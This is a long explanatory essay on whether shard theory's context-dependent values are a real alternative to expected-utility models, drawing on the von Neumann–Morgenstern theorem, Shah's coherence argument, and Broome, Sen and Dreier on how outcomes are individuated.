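# Are context-dependent values a real alternative to utility functions, or the same thing in other words?

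## Utility functions, context-dependent values and the objection

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out shard theory in 2022 as a research programme about how people and trained AI systems come to have values. On their account, a person's values are many separate influences on decisions, each formed by past rewards and active only in some situations.

In the usual model in economics and decision theory, by contrast, an agent (any person, animal or machine that makes choices) has a single utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes the agent prefers. Critics of shard theory reply that any pattern of behaviour maximises some utility function, so describing values as context-dependent only restates the old model in new notation. Whether they are right depends largely on what "has a utility function" means, and people on both sides have used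 the phrase in more than one way.

### Outcomes, policies and expected utility

An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns numbers to. It can be an end state, such as "the agent has eaten an apple", or a history, which is the whole sequence of the agent's situations and actions. For example, the agent walked into the kitchen, saw an apple and a cake, and took the apple. Utility theory doesn't specify how finely to distinguish outcomes, and much of the dispute depends on that freedom.

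A policy specifies what an agent would do in every situation, including situations that never arise. Two people who have eaten identical breakfasts all their lives can still have different policies if one would eat meat on a desert island and the other would starve rather than eat it.

Most choices have uncertain results, so the theory needs a way to rate an option that could turn out in several ways. It uses expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If option L leads to outcome O₁ with probability p₁, to O₂ with probability p₂ and so on, then

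EU(L) = p₁ · u(O₁) + p₂ · u(O₂) + …

and an agent that maximises expected utility takes the option with the highest total. The probabilities may be the agent's own degrees of belief or objective chances. The formalism is compatible with both, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

For such averages to make sense, the numbers have to represent how much the agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as which it prefers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates how to measure this with someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If we give Amsterdam the number 0 and Cardiff 1, we can find Bangkok's number by offering this person a choice between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and varying the odds until the two seem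 equally good. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok's utility is 3/4, because 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. If we had given Amsterdam 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok's would be 4. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but Bangkok's utility is always three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The holiday example assumes that people rate lotteries by expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that gives the exact conditions under which an agent's preferences fit that pattern. It is the best-known representation theorem, meaning a proof that choices obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising some utility function. The theorem's four axioms concern only preferences, not utility.

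Completeness requires that, for any two options A and B, the agent likes A at least as much as B, or B at least as much as A, or both, in which case it is indifferent. A person who finds two goods incomparable violates this axiom. The Encyclopedia's example is a comparison between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. Many economists, though, take "prefers A" to mean only "picks A when both are on offer", and an agent that has to pick something will then always satisfy the axiom. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgment that explains the choice, so for them an agent can choose between two options and still violate completeness.

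Transitivity rules out preferences that run in a circle. If B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C must be at least as good as A. A car buyer could break this rule by judging A against B on speed, B against C on safety, and A against C on looks, because a different feature stands out in each pair. The buyer might then prefer B to A, C to B, and A to C.

The continuity axiom requires that if B is better than A and worse than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. So no outcome is so bad that the agent refuses every gamble containing it, however small the chance. Many people who say they would not risk their lives for ten dollars at any odds will still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar note, and so accept a tiny chance of being killed by a car.

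Independence is the most disputed of the four. It says that if an agent likes B at least as much as A, it must also like "B with probability p, otherwise C" at least as much as "A with probability p, otherwise C", whatever C is, because the part the two lotteries share should make no difference. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais constructed a case in which many people break this rule. Suppose people are offered a draw with a hundred tickets. They first choose between a certain $2,400 and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 tickets and nothing on the last one. Many take the certain money. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33 tickets, and many now go for the larger prize. The second pair is the first pair with $2,400 removed from the same 66 tickets in both options, so this switch violates independence.

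The theorem concerns a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. That function is unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

This result shows that a description exists, but gives no information about what happens inside the agent. The philosophers Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, note that we can represent a cash machine as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though nobody concludes that it is one. They also imagine Sherlock Holmes as a true maximiser of expected utility whose preferences obey the axioms. If his beliefs and desires were replaced with Moriarty's but his preferences over options stayed the same, the theorem would assign him the same utility function,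 although he would no longer be acting on the beliefs and desires he has. We therefore learn little about his "actual decision making algorithm" by representing him as a maximiser. Meacham and Weisberg are criticising the use of such theorems to define belief and desire, but their point applies equally to machines.

The theorem starts from a single preference ordering and gives conditions under which numbers can represent it. An agent whose ordering changes with its surroundings might satisfy all four axioms in each setting, but before applying the theorem to the agent as a whole, we would have to decide whether those orderings count as one.

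### How values form according to shard theory

Turner and Pope explain values by reinforcement, the process in which a reward makes whatever led up to it more likely to happen again. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes values on this view as "contextually activated influences on decision-making" formed by reinforcement events. Each such influence is called a shard.

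Shard theory's own example is a baby with some juice. The baby's brain has circuitry, present from birth, that produces a reward signal when sugar reaches the tongue. When the baby happens to grab a pouch of juice and drink, the reward leads the brain's learning process to strengthen the computations that were active just before, including something like "if there is a pouch in front of me, reach for it". That computation is then more likely to run the next time a pouch appears, but it does not run when the baby is in the bath with no juice in sight. As the baby builds up a picture of the world, the influence becomes more sophisticated and steers the baby towards juice itself, even when it is out of view. By then the baby has a juice shard. It has other shards too, say for adults' attention and for toys, and a baby who turns back and forth between an interesting visitor and a bottle is being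 influenced by two of them.

CHAI's summary gives the same account of friendship. When a friend smiles, the reward centre activates and the brain strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. David Udell's *Shard Theory*, an overview of the programme, applies the account to people and to AI models that learn by reinforcement.

In this picture, reward and value are different things. Reward shapes the baby's computations, but the baby reaches for juice, not for reward. Pope made the same distinction for language models in a 2023 interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast about AI safety. He said that training adjusted GPT-4 to reduce its errors in predicting text, but that reducing prediction error is not GPT-4's goal, insofar as it has goals. We therefore have to look for a utility function, in the sense used here, in the trained agent, because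 we can't directly infer it from the training signal.

Pope also distinguished two ways in which people have values. One is the ability to compare plans or outcomes and say which is better, which a utility function models naturally. The other affects which plans come to mind before any comparison. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters carrying her to safety, not of an explosion that would also get her out. A ranking of options doesn't describe where the options come from, so if Pope is right, the utility model of a person leaves out a part of their decision-making that already contains much of what they care about.

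In 2022, shard theory lacked a precise definition of a shard, a procedure for finding shards in a trained network, and a rule for how several active shards combine to produce one action. Those gaps make it harder to say how the theory's predictions differ from those of a utility function.

### An apple, a cake and the objection

A hypothetical example shows where the two descriptions agree. An agent chooses between an apple and a cake in two different settings.

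| Setting | On offer | The agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | apple, cake | apple |
| Party | apple, cake | cake |

The agent is not indifferent between the foods, and it makes the same choices whenever it returns to the same setting.

A shard theorist would explain this table by saying that one influence, perhaps a habit of eating healthily, is active in the kitchen, and another, perhaps a liking for joining in, is active at parties. A critic can object that a single utility function explains it equally well. If "cake at a party" and "cake in the kitchen" count as different outcomes, which utility theory allows, one fixed ranking of outcomes fits both rows. A short proof shows that the same method works for every possible policy. The critic concludes that the agent had a utility function all along, and that "context-dependent values" is another name for it.

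People also make choices like this in real life. Meacham and Weisberg observe that many shoppers will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, though both trips save ten dollars. One can still say that these shoppers maximise utility by supposing that they enjoy a bargain and that ten dollars off groceries feels like a better one. Meacham and Weisberg accept that such an explanation is always available, and they object to it for that reason. If utility includes every impulse and habit, it is just whatever part of people's preferences their beliefs don't explain, and the claim that people maximise it becomes trivial.

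Some people sympathetic to shard theory have adopted the critics' notation. The essay *ai agents have contextual utility functions*, published in April 2026 and indebted to Turner and Pope, replaces the usual utility function over states of the world with a function of both the state and the context. An ordinary utility function is the special case in which the context makes no difference. The author uses this distinction to challenge a familiar argument for expecting disaster from superintelligent AI. He or she rejects the premise that such a system would pursue one fixed utility function at humanity's expense, but accepts most of the rest of the argument.

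The essay also clears up a common confusion about shard theory, which disputes that an agent's ranking of goods stays the same across contexts, not that one utility function can cover many goods. The apple-and-cake agent values only two goods, but it ranks them differently in the kitchen and at the party. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the case for disaster, has answered that it makes no difference whether an AI wants one thing or a hundred. He is right about the number of goods, but his answer doesn't address the change in ranking.

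### What "it has a utility function" can mean

Someone who says that the agent in the table has a utility function might be making any of three claims.

The weakest claim is that some utility function describes the agent's choices. The critic is right on this behavioural reading. But the claim seems to exclude nothing, since it would have been equally true if the agent had taken the cake in the kitchen and the apple at the party, or had changed its mind every week.

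A stronger claim is that some utility function describes the agent's choices over outcomes that leave the context out. Here those outcomes are just "apple" and "cake", and the claim is false because the kitchen row requires a higher number for the apple and the party row requires a higher number for the cake. With two foods and two settings, there are four possible tables of firm choices, and a utility function over the foods alone fits two of them. With ten settings there are 1,024 possible tables, and it still fits only two. A single observation of an agent in a new setting could therefore refute the claim. The 2026 essay uses a similar count to argue that AI systems start out with context-dependent values. That argument is reasonable for a policy drawn at random, but training is not a random draw, so the count alone cannot show what kind of values training produces.

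The remaining claim is the mechanistic one, that something inside the agent computes a utility function and the resulting numbers cause its choice. The table cannot settle whether this is true. The essay concedes the same point about the two-part function, since one can rewrite any policy in that form without showing that the underlying algorithm works that way.

Much of the argument over shard theory goes wrong because each side defends a different claim. Critics establish the behavioural claim. Turner and Pope mainly deny that a person or a trained network contains one fixed ranking that drives everything it does, which concerns the other two claims.

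Whether a utility function describes a machine's choices is a separate question from whether the machine computes one. If apples are red and cakes are not, a machine whose only reflex is to grab the reddest object in view will take the apple over the cake in every setting. A utility function over the foods alone describes its choices perfectly, yet it computes no utilities. Another machine might look up a number for each food in each setting and take the food with the higher number. This machine literally computes a utility function, but it can still take the apple in the kitchen and the cake at the party, in which case no utility function over the foods alone describes its choices.

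## The case that it is the same thing in other words

The critic can fit one ranking to any policy, however erratic, in the same way as for the apple-and-cake agent, and the proof is only a few lines long.

### A utility function for any policy

A deterministic policy specifies exactly one next action after any history so far. Any such policy can be used to define a utility function over the complete histories the agent could pass through. A history has utility 1 if every action in it is the one the policy would take at that point, and 0 otherwise.

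An agent that follows the policy always ends up with a history worth 1, even if the world is unpredictable. If a coin toss decides whether the agent goes to the kitchen or the party, its actions match the policy either way. Its expected utility is therefore 1, and no other policy can do better because no history is worth more than 1. Another policy can tie only if it differs only in situations that have no chance of arising. Otherwise it has some chance of scoring 0, so its expected utility is below 1.

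Suppose the apple-and-cake agent visits the kitchen and then the party, and takes one food in each. There are four possible histories.

| In the kitchen | At the party | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| apple | cake | 1 |
| apple | apple | 0 |
| cake | cake | 0 |
| cake | apple | 0 |

If the agent had taken the cake in the kitchen and the apple at the party, we would move the 1 to the last row, and the agent would still be a maximiser. The method also works for people who make Allais's choices. These choices violate independence if outcomes are sums of money, but if a history records which gambles were on offer, a function that gives 1 to those two choices and 0 to everything else describes them perfectly.

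Some versions of the construction award a point for each action that matches the policy, and these can fail when runs differ in length. For example, a policy's first move might be to press a button that ends the run, which earns one point. An agent that leaves the button alone misses that point, but if it then follows the policy for ten more steps it earns ten, so the policy no longer gets the top score. All-or-nothing scoring avoids this problem, and so does assuming that every run has the same length.

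The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the idea in a 2018 essay, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, and AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* notes that others had made the observation before him. He wanted to show that we can't infer that an AI system pursues goals just because we can describe it as maximising expected utility, and he wasn't criticising shard theory. His examples were a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A", and an agent whose action for every history comes from a randomly generated list. The proof covers the last agent too, because its list is generated only once and the agent then follows it exactly.

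Shah argued that all three can be modelled as expected utility maximisers, and that there is no particular way to exploit any of them. He also found it hard to see the twitching robot as having preferences at all. So a critic who relies on this construction has shown that an agent made of shards maximises a utility function in the same sense that the twitching robot does. Whether that tells us anything about the agent depends on what we count as an outcome.

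The construction has a limit when the policy itself involves chance. Suppose that at parties the agent picks the apple half the time and the cake half the time. If an apple at a party has utility a and a cake there has utility c, the agent's expected utility at each party is (a + c)/2, which is less than the larger of the two unless a = c. The agent therefore maximises expected utility only if the foods tie, and then always taking the cake, or taking it nine times in ten, would be just as good.

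The same reasoning covers every policy that randomises. Its expected utility is a weighted average of the expected utilities of the deterministic policies it mixes, so at least one of those must do at least as well. A randomising policy can therefore be among the best under a utility function, but never the only best one. Language models that draw each next word from a probability distribution are policies of this kind.

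Critics can get around this by counting the random draw as part of the agent's situation. Given the result of the draw, the policy specifies a single action, and the 0-and-1 function works as before. The drawback is that outcomes then have to include the result of the agent's internal random draw.

### Context inside the outcome

A milder version of the objection keeps the foods in view and gives a number to each pair of food and place.

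| Place | Apple | Cake |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 3 | 2 |
| Party | 1 | 4 |

The agent takes the food with the higher number in its row. Utility theory allows a function like this one. The essay *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* similarly argues, about AI systems, that a utility function can depend on much more than the resources an agent owns. Introductory economics treats preferences as a simple function of a basket of goods for convenience, but according to the essay, many people in AI safety seem to regard such preferences as the natural kind, or even as what maximising expected utility means.

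Unlike the 0-and-1 function, these four numbers can be used to make a prediction that could turn out wrong. Suppose the agent has to pack its food before it knows where it will eat, and the chance of a party is p. The expected utility of packing the apple is 3(1 − p) + 1p, or 3 − 2p. For the cake it is 2(1 − p) + 4p, or 2 + 2p. The two are equal when p is 1/4, so the agent should pack the apple if p is lower and the cake if p is higher.

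If the agent does switch at one in four, the critic has a good case. A single scale weighs the two influences against each other and predicts a choice that the original observations didn't include. Someone who says that a healthy-eating influence is active in kitchens and a sociable one at parties can't predict what the agent will pack without a rule for combining the two.

Another agent could make the same choices in the kitchen and at the party but pack differently. It packs in the kitchen, where only the healthy-eating influence is active, so it packs the apple even when it knows it is going to a party. At the party, it would swap the apple for cake. The four numbers don't fit this agent, because they make cake the better food for a party wherever the agent is when it decides.

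The critic can restore the fit by adding the place of decision to the outcome, which utility theory allows, so that "apple at a party, packed in the kitchen" gets its own utility. But then both agents count as maximisers, and the critic can no longer say which one to expect. The first agent has a fixed ranking of foods in places, while the second agent's ranking changes with its surroundings, which is what shard theorists mean by context-dependent values. Calling both of them utility maximisers doesn't remove this difference, which matters a great deal for predicting what an AI system will do now to prepare for a situation it will face later.

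### Different influences, coherent choices

A less trivial form of the objection concerns capable agents and doesn't depend on being able to describe every policy as maximising some utility function. Some people sympathetic to shard theory argue that trained agents are not expected utility maximisers because their decisions have many context-dependent influences. Critics answer that this doesn't follow, because influences active at different times can add up to coherent choices.

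In simple cases, context-dependent values can be expressed as a single utility function. Suppose an agent maximises one utility function in the kitchen and another at parties, and that what it chooses in one place has no effect on where it goes next or what it finds there. Its total utility for the day is the sum of the two, so maximising each also maximises the total. The agent therefore maximises a single utility function exactly, even though it switches between two and never considers their sum.

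The regimes cause trouble only when a choice made under one affects what happens under the other, as with the agent that packs an apple for a party and gets 1 when it could have had 4. Critics can respond with shard theory's own account of learning. If bad packing leads to less reward, learning may strengthen whatever thoughts led to good packing, such as "what will I want when I get there?" A habit of thinking about coherence, and so of not giving things up for nothing, would also be formed by reinforcement. That habit would be a shard in shard theory's terms, and it would make the agent's choices fit one utility function.

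Some lapses would probably remain. The critics think an agent that switches between regimes of maximising is still nearly a maximiser, and that a definition strict enough to exclude it would be silly. How near it comes depends on how much the lapses lower its score. If our agent goes to ten parties and has to pack for only one, it scores 37, where the best possible total is 40 and the worst is 10, so it gets nine tenths of the way from worst to best. If it had to pack for all ten, it would score 10. An AI system that carries out long projects is more like the second case, since much of what it does at one stage determines its options at the next. The argument that switching is nearly maximising is therefore weakest for the systems people worry about most, unless those systems have a strong habit of checking for coherence.

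Critics can also say that the worry about advanced AI doesn't depend on exact maximising. AI Impacts makes a simpler argument that highly intelligent, goal-directed systems will probably be better than we are at attaining their goals, which is a serious risk to the extent that those goals may differ from ours. A system whose goals vary with context could still fit that description.

The critics conclude from this that talk of shards adds nothing by itself. Either there are good arguments that capable agents will maximise expected utility, in which case the agents' many influences will end up producing something close to that, or the arguments are bad and we can reject them without mentioning shards. The usual argument is that an agent must act as if it maximised expected utility to avoid exploitation. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examines this argument for AI systems at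 least as cognitively capable as humans. *There are no coherence theorems* disputes that any theorem supports the argument. That objection is about what the theorems prove, so anyone could accept it without having a view about how values form.

This dilemma leaves out the possibility that the arguments for maximising are right, and an agent would be better off without its lapses, but training doesn't remove them. A trained system acquires only what its training, or its own later reasoning, gives it. Someone could accept that every lapse makes the agent worse off and still doubt that reinforcement will remove them all, because training may never include the situations in which a lapse does harm, or the learning process may strengthen the wrong computation. Those are claims about how values form, so shard theory does bear on whether we can use good arguments for maximising to predict what training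 will produce.

But anyone who argues this has to explain what does happen to a collection of shards as an agent becomes more capable. In *ricraz's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo complained that advocates of shard theory were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational maximiser that they ignored how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. He thought this was the most interesting question about shards.

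### "A shard did it"

Critics can also call shard theory trivial. If someone eats the cake, we can credit a cake shard, and if they refuse it, a health shard. If they hesitate, we can say both were active. Because this kind of explanation fits any behavior, it has the same fault as the 0-and-1 function.

Some people who find shard theory promising share the concern. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* calls it a "dreadful problem" that no one has a way to attach numbers to the theory's concepts, which makes it difficult to prove any particular shard explanation wrong. The paper proposes giving each shard a number of bids in each context, representing its weight in the agent's decision. The example is an agent with two shards, one favouring doughnuts and the other favouring being thin.

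| Context | Doughnut shard | Thinness shard |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut in the room | 10 | 1 |
| Doughnut in the next room | 5 | 1 |
| Mirror in the room | 1 | 10 |
| Unremarkable room | 1 | 1 |

This looks rather like the table of utilities for foods and places, but these numbers weight the influences on a decision, whereas the utilities rated its outcomes. The model also needs a rule for when several contexts apply at once. The author considers adding or multiplying the bids and leaves the choice to experiment.

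The choice between adding and multiplying can change the prediction. Suppose there is a mirror in the room and a doughnut in each of two neighbouring rooms, and both doughnuts count in full. If we add, the thinness shard wins by 12 bids to 11. If we multiply, the doughnut shard wins by 25 to 10. The author suspects that a second doughnut should count for less than the first, which would require another rule. Until someone settles such questions, a shard theorist can explain either result afterwards.

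When asked how to test shard theory, the author described an AI agent searching a maze for cheese. A researcher might propose one shard for moving towards the cheese and another for moving to the upper right corner, with bids that depend on the distance from the cheese. This model would fail if no consistent function from contexts to bids predicted the agent's moves. It would also fail if the only function that worked was a list of every situation and the agent's move in it. Such a list is shard theory's equivalent of the 0-and-1 function, and requiring a short description solves the problem in both cases.

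A reader then asked whether the assumption that shards are reasonably farsighted, or standard expected utility maximisers, is what stops people from saying "a shard bid on it" about any behaviour. "Basically, yes," the author replied. This strongly supports the critic's case, because it puts a utility function inside each shard. But other shard theorists need not accept it. The baby's first juice shard was only a tendency to reach for a pouch within reach, which involves no foresight.

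Defenders of shard theory have a better answer to the charge, which is that the theory rules out some behaviour because shards are active only in contexts that resemble those in which reinforcement formed them. In well-known experiments on obedience, people followed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. A shard theorist would say that most people have learned to defer to doctors and other authorities, and that the lab coat activated that habit. If ordinary people became especially deferential around chihuahuas, that would be evidence against the theory, because nothing in a normal upbringing rewards it. The bare claim that people maximise some utility function is compatible with either finding.

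This answer counters the charge that shards can explain any behaviour, but its strength depends on knowing an agent's past. We rarely have a record of what reinforced a person's habits, so if someone did defer to chihuahuas, a shard theorist could always suppose that something in their childhood explained it. The answer also depends on which contexts count as similar. A lab coat resembles both a doctor's coat and a butcher's, and in 2022 shard theory had no measure of similarity for deciding which resemblance matters.

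Both problems are easier to deal with in artificial systems, because researchers can choose the rewards and training situations, write down where they expect each influence to be active, and then test the system in a new situation. Even if the prediction succeeded, a critic could express it in utilities by giving high numbers to actions in contexts like the ones where reward followed them. The numbers would describe the agent well, but the critic would have had to take them from a theory of how reinforcement forms context-dependent values.

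## What counts as an outcome

A critic of shard theory can fit a utility function to any agent if an outcome can include anything. Defenders of shard theory reply that utility theory then gives no information about how an agent behaves, because it would hold whatever the agent did.

A utility function over pairs of food and place can fit the apple-and-cake agent, but one over foods alone cannot. Using pairs would still work however many places we added, because choices made in different places never compare the same pairs. If bread is also on offer, the agent could rank the three foods in six ways in the kitchen and six at the party, which makes 36 combinations. Each of the 36 combinations fits some utility function over food-and-place pairs, but only the six in which the two rankings agree fit a utility function over foods alone.

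The function over pairs still limits what the agent may pack for a party, but that limit disappears once the outcome also includes where the agent makes the decision. Utility theory therefore gradually loses its content as outcomes are described in more detail, and both sides need a reason to stop at a particular level of detail. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't supply one, because it starts from a set of outcomes that somebody has already chosen.

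### Shah's argument about intelligent agents

*Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (Shah's 2018 essay under another title) responds to an argument about advanced AI. According to that argument, anyone who departs from expected utility theory follows a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and does better in at least one situation. If we could spot such a mistake in an agent much cleverer than us, the agent could spot it too and would presumably correct it. The conclusion is that we should model very intelligent agents as maximisers of expected utility, which are dangerous.

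Shah rejected the last step. The dangers people have described apply to agents that pursue goals in the world or explicitly maximise a reward, and his 0-and-1 construction shows that an agent can count as a maximiser without doing either. He accepted that people might build goal-directed systems anyway, but that is a prediction about people and doesn't follow from the theorem.

The theorem has little force here because most of its axioms are about lotteries. In a deterministic world that the agent understands perfectly, there are no lotteries, and the only remaining requirement is a transitive ordering of outcomes. If outcomes are whole histories, any behavior meets that requirement, because we only ever see the agent pick one history over the others and can put that history at the top of the ordering. In a later comment, Shah asked people who fear advanced AI whether they would stop fearing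 it in a deterministic universe that it could predict. Presumably they would not, yet in that universe the theorem amounts to little more than transitivity, and nobody would try to derive a catastrophe from transitivity. He concluded that the danger must lie in how an AI system ranks particular outcomes, which the theorem leaves open.

One reviewer of the essay read the original argument more modestly, as claiming that if an agent already pursues goals, expected utility is the right mathematics for describing how it does so. That may well be true, but a critic can't use it to show that an agent made of shards pursues one goal.

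Shah suggested treating the theorem as a way to describe an agent's choices briefly. Without any axioms, we would have to record its choice for each of the N(N−1)/2 pairs of N outcomes. If its choices are transitive, a ranked list of the outcomes is enough. Lotteries make the number of possible choices infinite, but we still need only N numbers to describe an agent that obeys all the axioms. For a hundred outcomes, a hundred numbers replace 4,950 comparisons and also determine the agent's choices between lotteries.

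How much a utility function shortens the description of an agent's choices depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose an agent chooses between apple and cake in ten different places, so a full record of its choices has ten entries. A utility function over foods needs two numbers, but one over food-and-place pairs needs twenty, which is longer than the record. Those twenty numbers also imply answers to 190 comparisons, of which the record covers only ten. The other 180 are across places, such as cake at a party versus an apple in the kitchen. The twenty numbers could be worth the extra length if the agent ever makes such choices, but otherwise they only restate the record.

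### Choices that depend on the menu

Economists and philosophers were arguing in the early 1990s about the same freedom in how we describe outcomes. Amartya Sen imagined a guest whose host offers two desserts and keeps whichever one the guest leaves. Mamou (2018) retells the example in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one. These choices run in a circle, though few people would call the guest irrational. The circle disappears if the description of each outcome includes whether the guest was greedy, not just which fruit the guest got.

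Sen also discussed people who always take the second-largest slice of cake. With two slices on the plate, they take the smaller one, and if someone adds a third slice larger than both, they switch to the slice they had turned down. In a similar case, a diner picks chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Here Sen's explanation is that the menu gives the diner information, since a restaurant that serves frog's legs probably has a good cook.

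Unlike the guest, the diner wants the same thing throughout, a well-cooked meal, and learns something from the menu. The difference matters for shard theory because if the apple-and-cake agent takes cake at parties only when hosts buy better cake, its values can stay the same while its beliefs about the cake vary from place to place.

In *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) concluded that the idea of choices being consistent in themselves is "essentially confused". He argued that we can't tell whether a set of choices is consistent without looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. If he is right, the table of what the agent eats in the kitchen and at the party isn't enough for the critic to infer a single utility function or for the shard theorist to infer an inconsistency.

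The philosopher John Broome had raised a problem for the same strategy in his 1991 book, *Weighing Goods*. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, goes through Broome's main example. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to refuse the mountains. We can remove this cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes, one with cowardice and one without. From best to worst, his ranking is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home with cowardice, which is transitive.

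Filipović's second example shows the drawback of splitting outcomes by context. Herb is buying shares and cares only about the return. He prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the idea of Fiat when Volkswagen is the alternative and likes it when Renault is. Splitting "Fiat" into "Fiat instead of Renault" and "Fiat instead of Volkswagen" makes Herb's preferences transitive as well. Any circular preferences can be made transitive this way, so requiring transitivity no longer rules anything out.

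The philosopher James Dreier (1996) saw the same threat in *Rational preference*, where he hoped to defend decision theory as an account of practical rationality and so needed it not to be empty. He argued that nobody could ever reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour alone. Suppose someone chooses X over Y on one day, Y over Z on the next, and Z over X on the day after. The Y of the first day differs from the Y of the second, if only in its date, so the choices don't form a circle. He also thought it misleading to treat decision theory as advice to maximise expected utility, because people who violate the axioms have no utility function to maximise and people who obey them are already maximising one. He wrote that the useful advice is "Attend to the Axioms!"

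### Whether "kitchen or party" passes Broome's test

Broome's remedy was to count "home" and "home with cowardice" as separate outcomes only if the cowardice gives Maurice a good reason to prefer one to the other. Broome also gave a version that lets us describe outcomes as finely as we like but requires the agent to be indifferent between any two whose differences give no good reason for a preference. For Broome, a difference gives such a reason if it affects how good the outcome is. Maurice meets this condition if staying at home really is cowardly when he could have gone to the mountains.

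Whether the apple-and-cake agent passes depends on why it takes the cake. Perhaps eating cake together is part of celebrating with friends, and bringing out an apple would be a small slight to the host. In that case, the party changes how good it is to eat the cake, so "cake at a party" and "cake in the kitchen" are different outcomes, and the critic can fit one utility function without making the theory trivial.

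But perhaps the cake is the same, nobody minds what the agent eats, and being at the party merely makes it think about pleasure, while being in the kitchen makes it think about health. Filipović mentions another of Broome's examples, in which comparing an outcome with different alternatives brings different considerations to mind. Broome would not count this as two different outcomes, because the outcome's actual goodness stays the same. By this standard, the agent ranks the same two outcomes in opposite orders, and no utility function fits it. This second explanation is very close to shard theory's own, in which the surroundings activate one influence or another. If we accept Broome's test, the critic's claim that any shard-like agent has a utility function is false for the agents that shard theory describes.

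Few critics are likely to accept the test. One difficulty is that it is vague in borderline cases. Filipović imagines that Maurice, if he stays at home, will watch a documentary about mountains, and that he would feel silly doing so after turning down a chance to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse, we have to know whether it is rational to care about the feeling, which is what the test was supposed to tell us. If the feeling counts, it's hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't. The same difficulty arises for an agent that would feel left out while eating an apple at a party.

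The other, deeper difficulty is that some preferences are irrational in themselves under the test, and many decision theorists follow David Hume in denying that any are. Hume thought it not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. Broome's follow-up chapter, *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), distinguishes extreme Humeans, who hold only that no preference is irrational in itself, from moderate ones, who add that some sets of preferences are irrational together. Broome argued that the moderate position is unstable. Without a rule about which differences matter, consistency forbids no pattern of real choices, and by accepting such a rule the Humean concedes that some preferences are irrational on their own. A critic of shard theory who believes that an AI system could want anything at all faces the same problem.

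Dreier tried to save the moderate view by asking about choices nobody could face. "Staying at home when the alternative is Rome" can never be offered against mountaineering, because then the alternative would be mountaineering. But Maurice can imagine the comparison, setting cowardice aside. If he would prefer home, his preferences are transitive, and if not, he is inconsistent. Mamou objects that Mauricette has the same circular preferences for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city, but home to Rome because she gets homesick in Italy when she knows she could have stayed. Nothing suggests that she would choose home over mountaineering in Dreier's imaginary comparison, so she fails his test although her reasons are as good as Maurice's. Filipović objects that the test is too lenient, since Herb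 could easily have all the imaginary preferences it requires.

Dreier's question is easier to ask of the apple-and-cake agent, because its preferences depend on where it is and not on the other item on the menu. When it packs in the kitchen, it chooses between having cake at the party and having an apple there. If it packs the apple and then wants to swap it, we can answer the question from its behaviour, as long as we don't count the place of packing as part of the outcome.

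Mamou thinks decision theory presupposes a description containing everything the agent cares about, and that judging descriptions is the job of a separate theory. Filipović answers that this excuses Herb too, since Herb cares what appears beside Fiat on the list. He thinks every remedy of this kind faces the same dilemma. If the agent's own concerns determine which outcomes are different, almost any preferences are allowed, and if something else does, we need a further theory of what is worth caring about. He would rather stop splitting outcomes and accept that rules such as transitivity hold only in some domains. For the foods, we could then demand consistency within the kitchen and within the party, but not across the two.

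### States, histories and a trip around the bay

Philosophers like Broome were asking what it is rational to prefer, but in 2019 Richard Ngo asked what it would mean for an AI system's behaviour over time to be coherent. The theorem is about an agent's preferences at one moment, over hypothetical lotteries with known probabilities, whereas we can observe an agent making a series of real choices. Ngo considered two definitions of coherence for an agent that moves between states by taking actions.

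In the first definition of coherence, the agent has preferences over states, where a state is a snapshot of the whole world at one instant. The agent is coherent if we can assign a reward to each state so that every action we see it take has the highest value available. The value of an action is the expected reward from the next step plus the expected value of the best action after that. In the second definition, the agent has preferences over whole histories. It is coherent if some policy, with some preferences over histories that obey the axioms, would explain every choice we observe.

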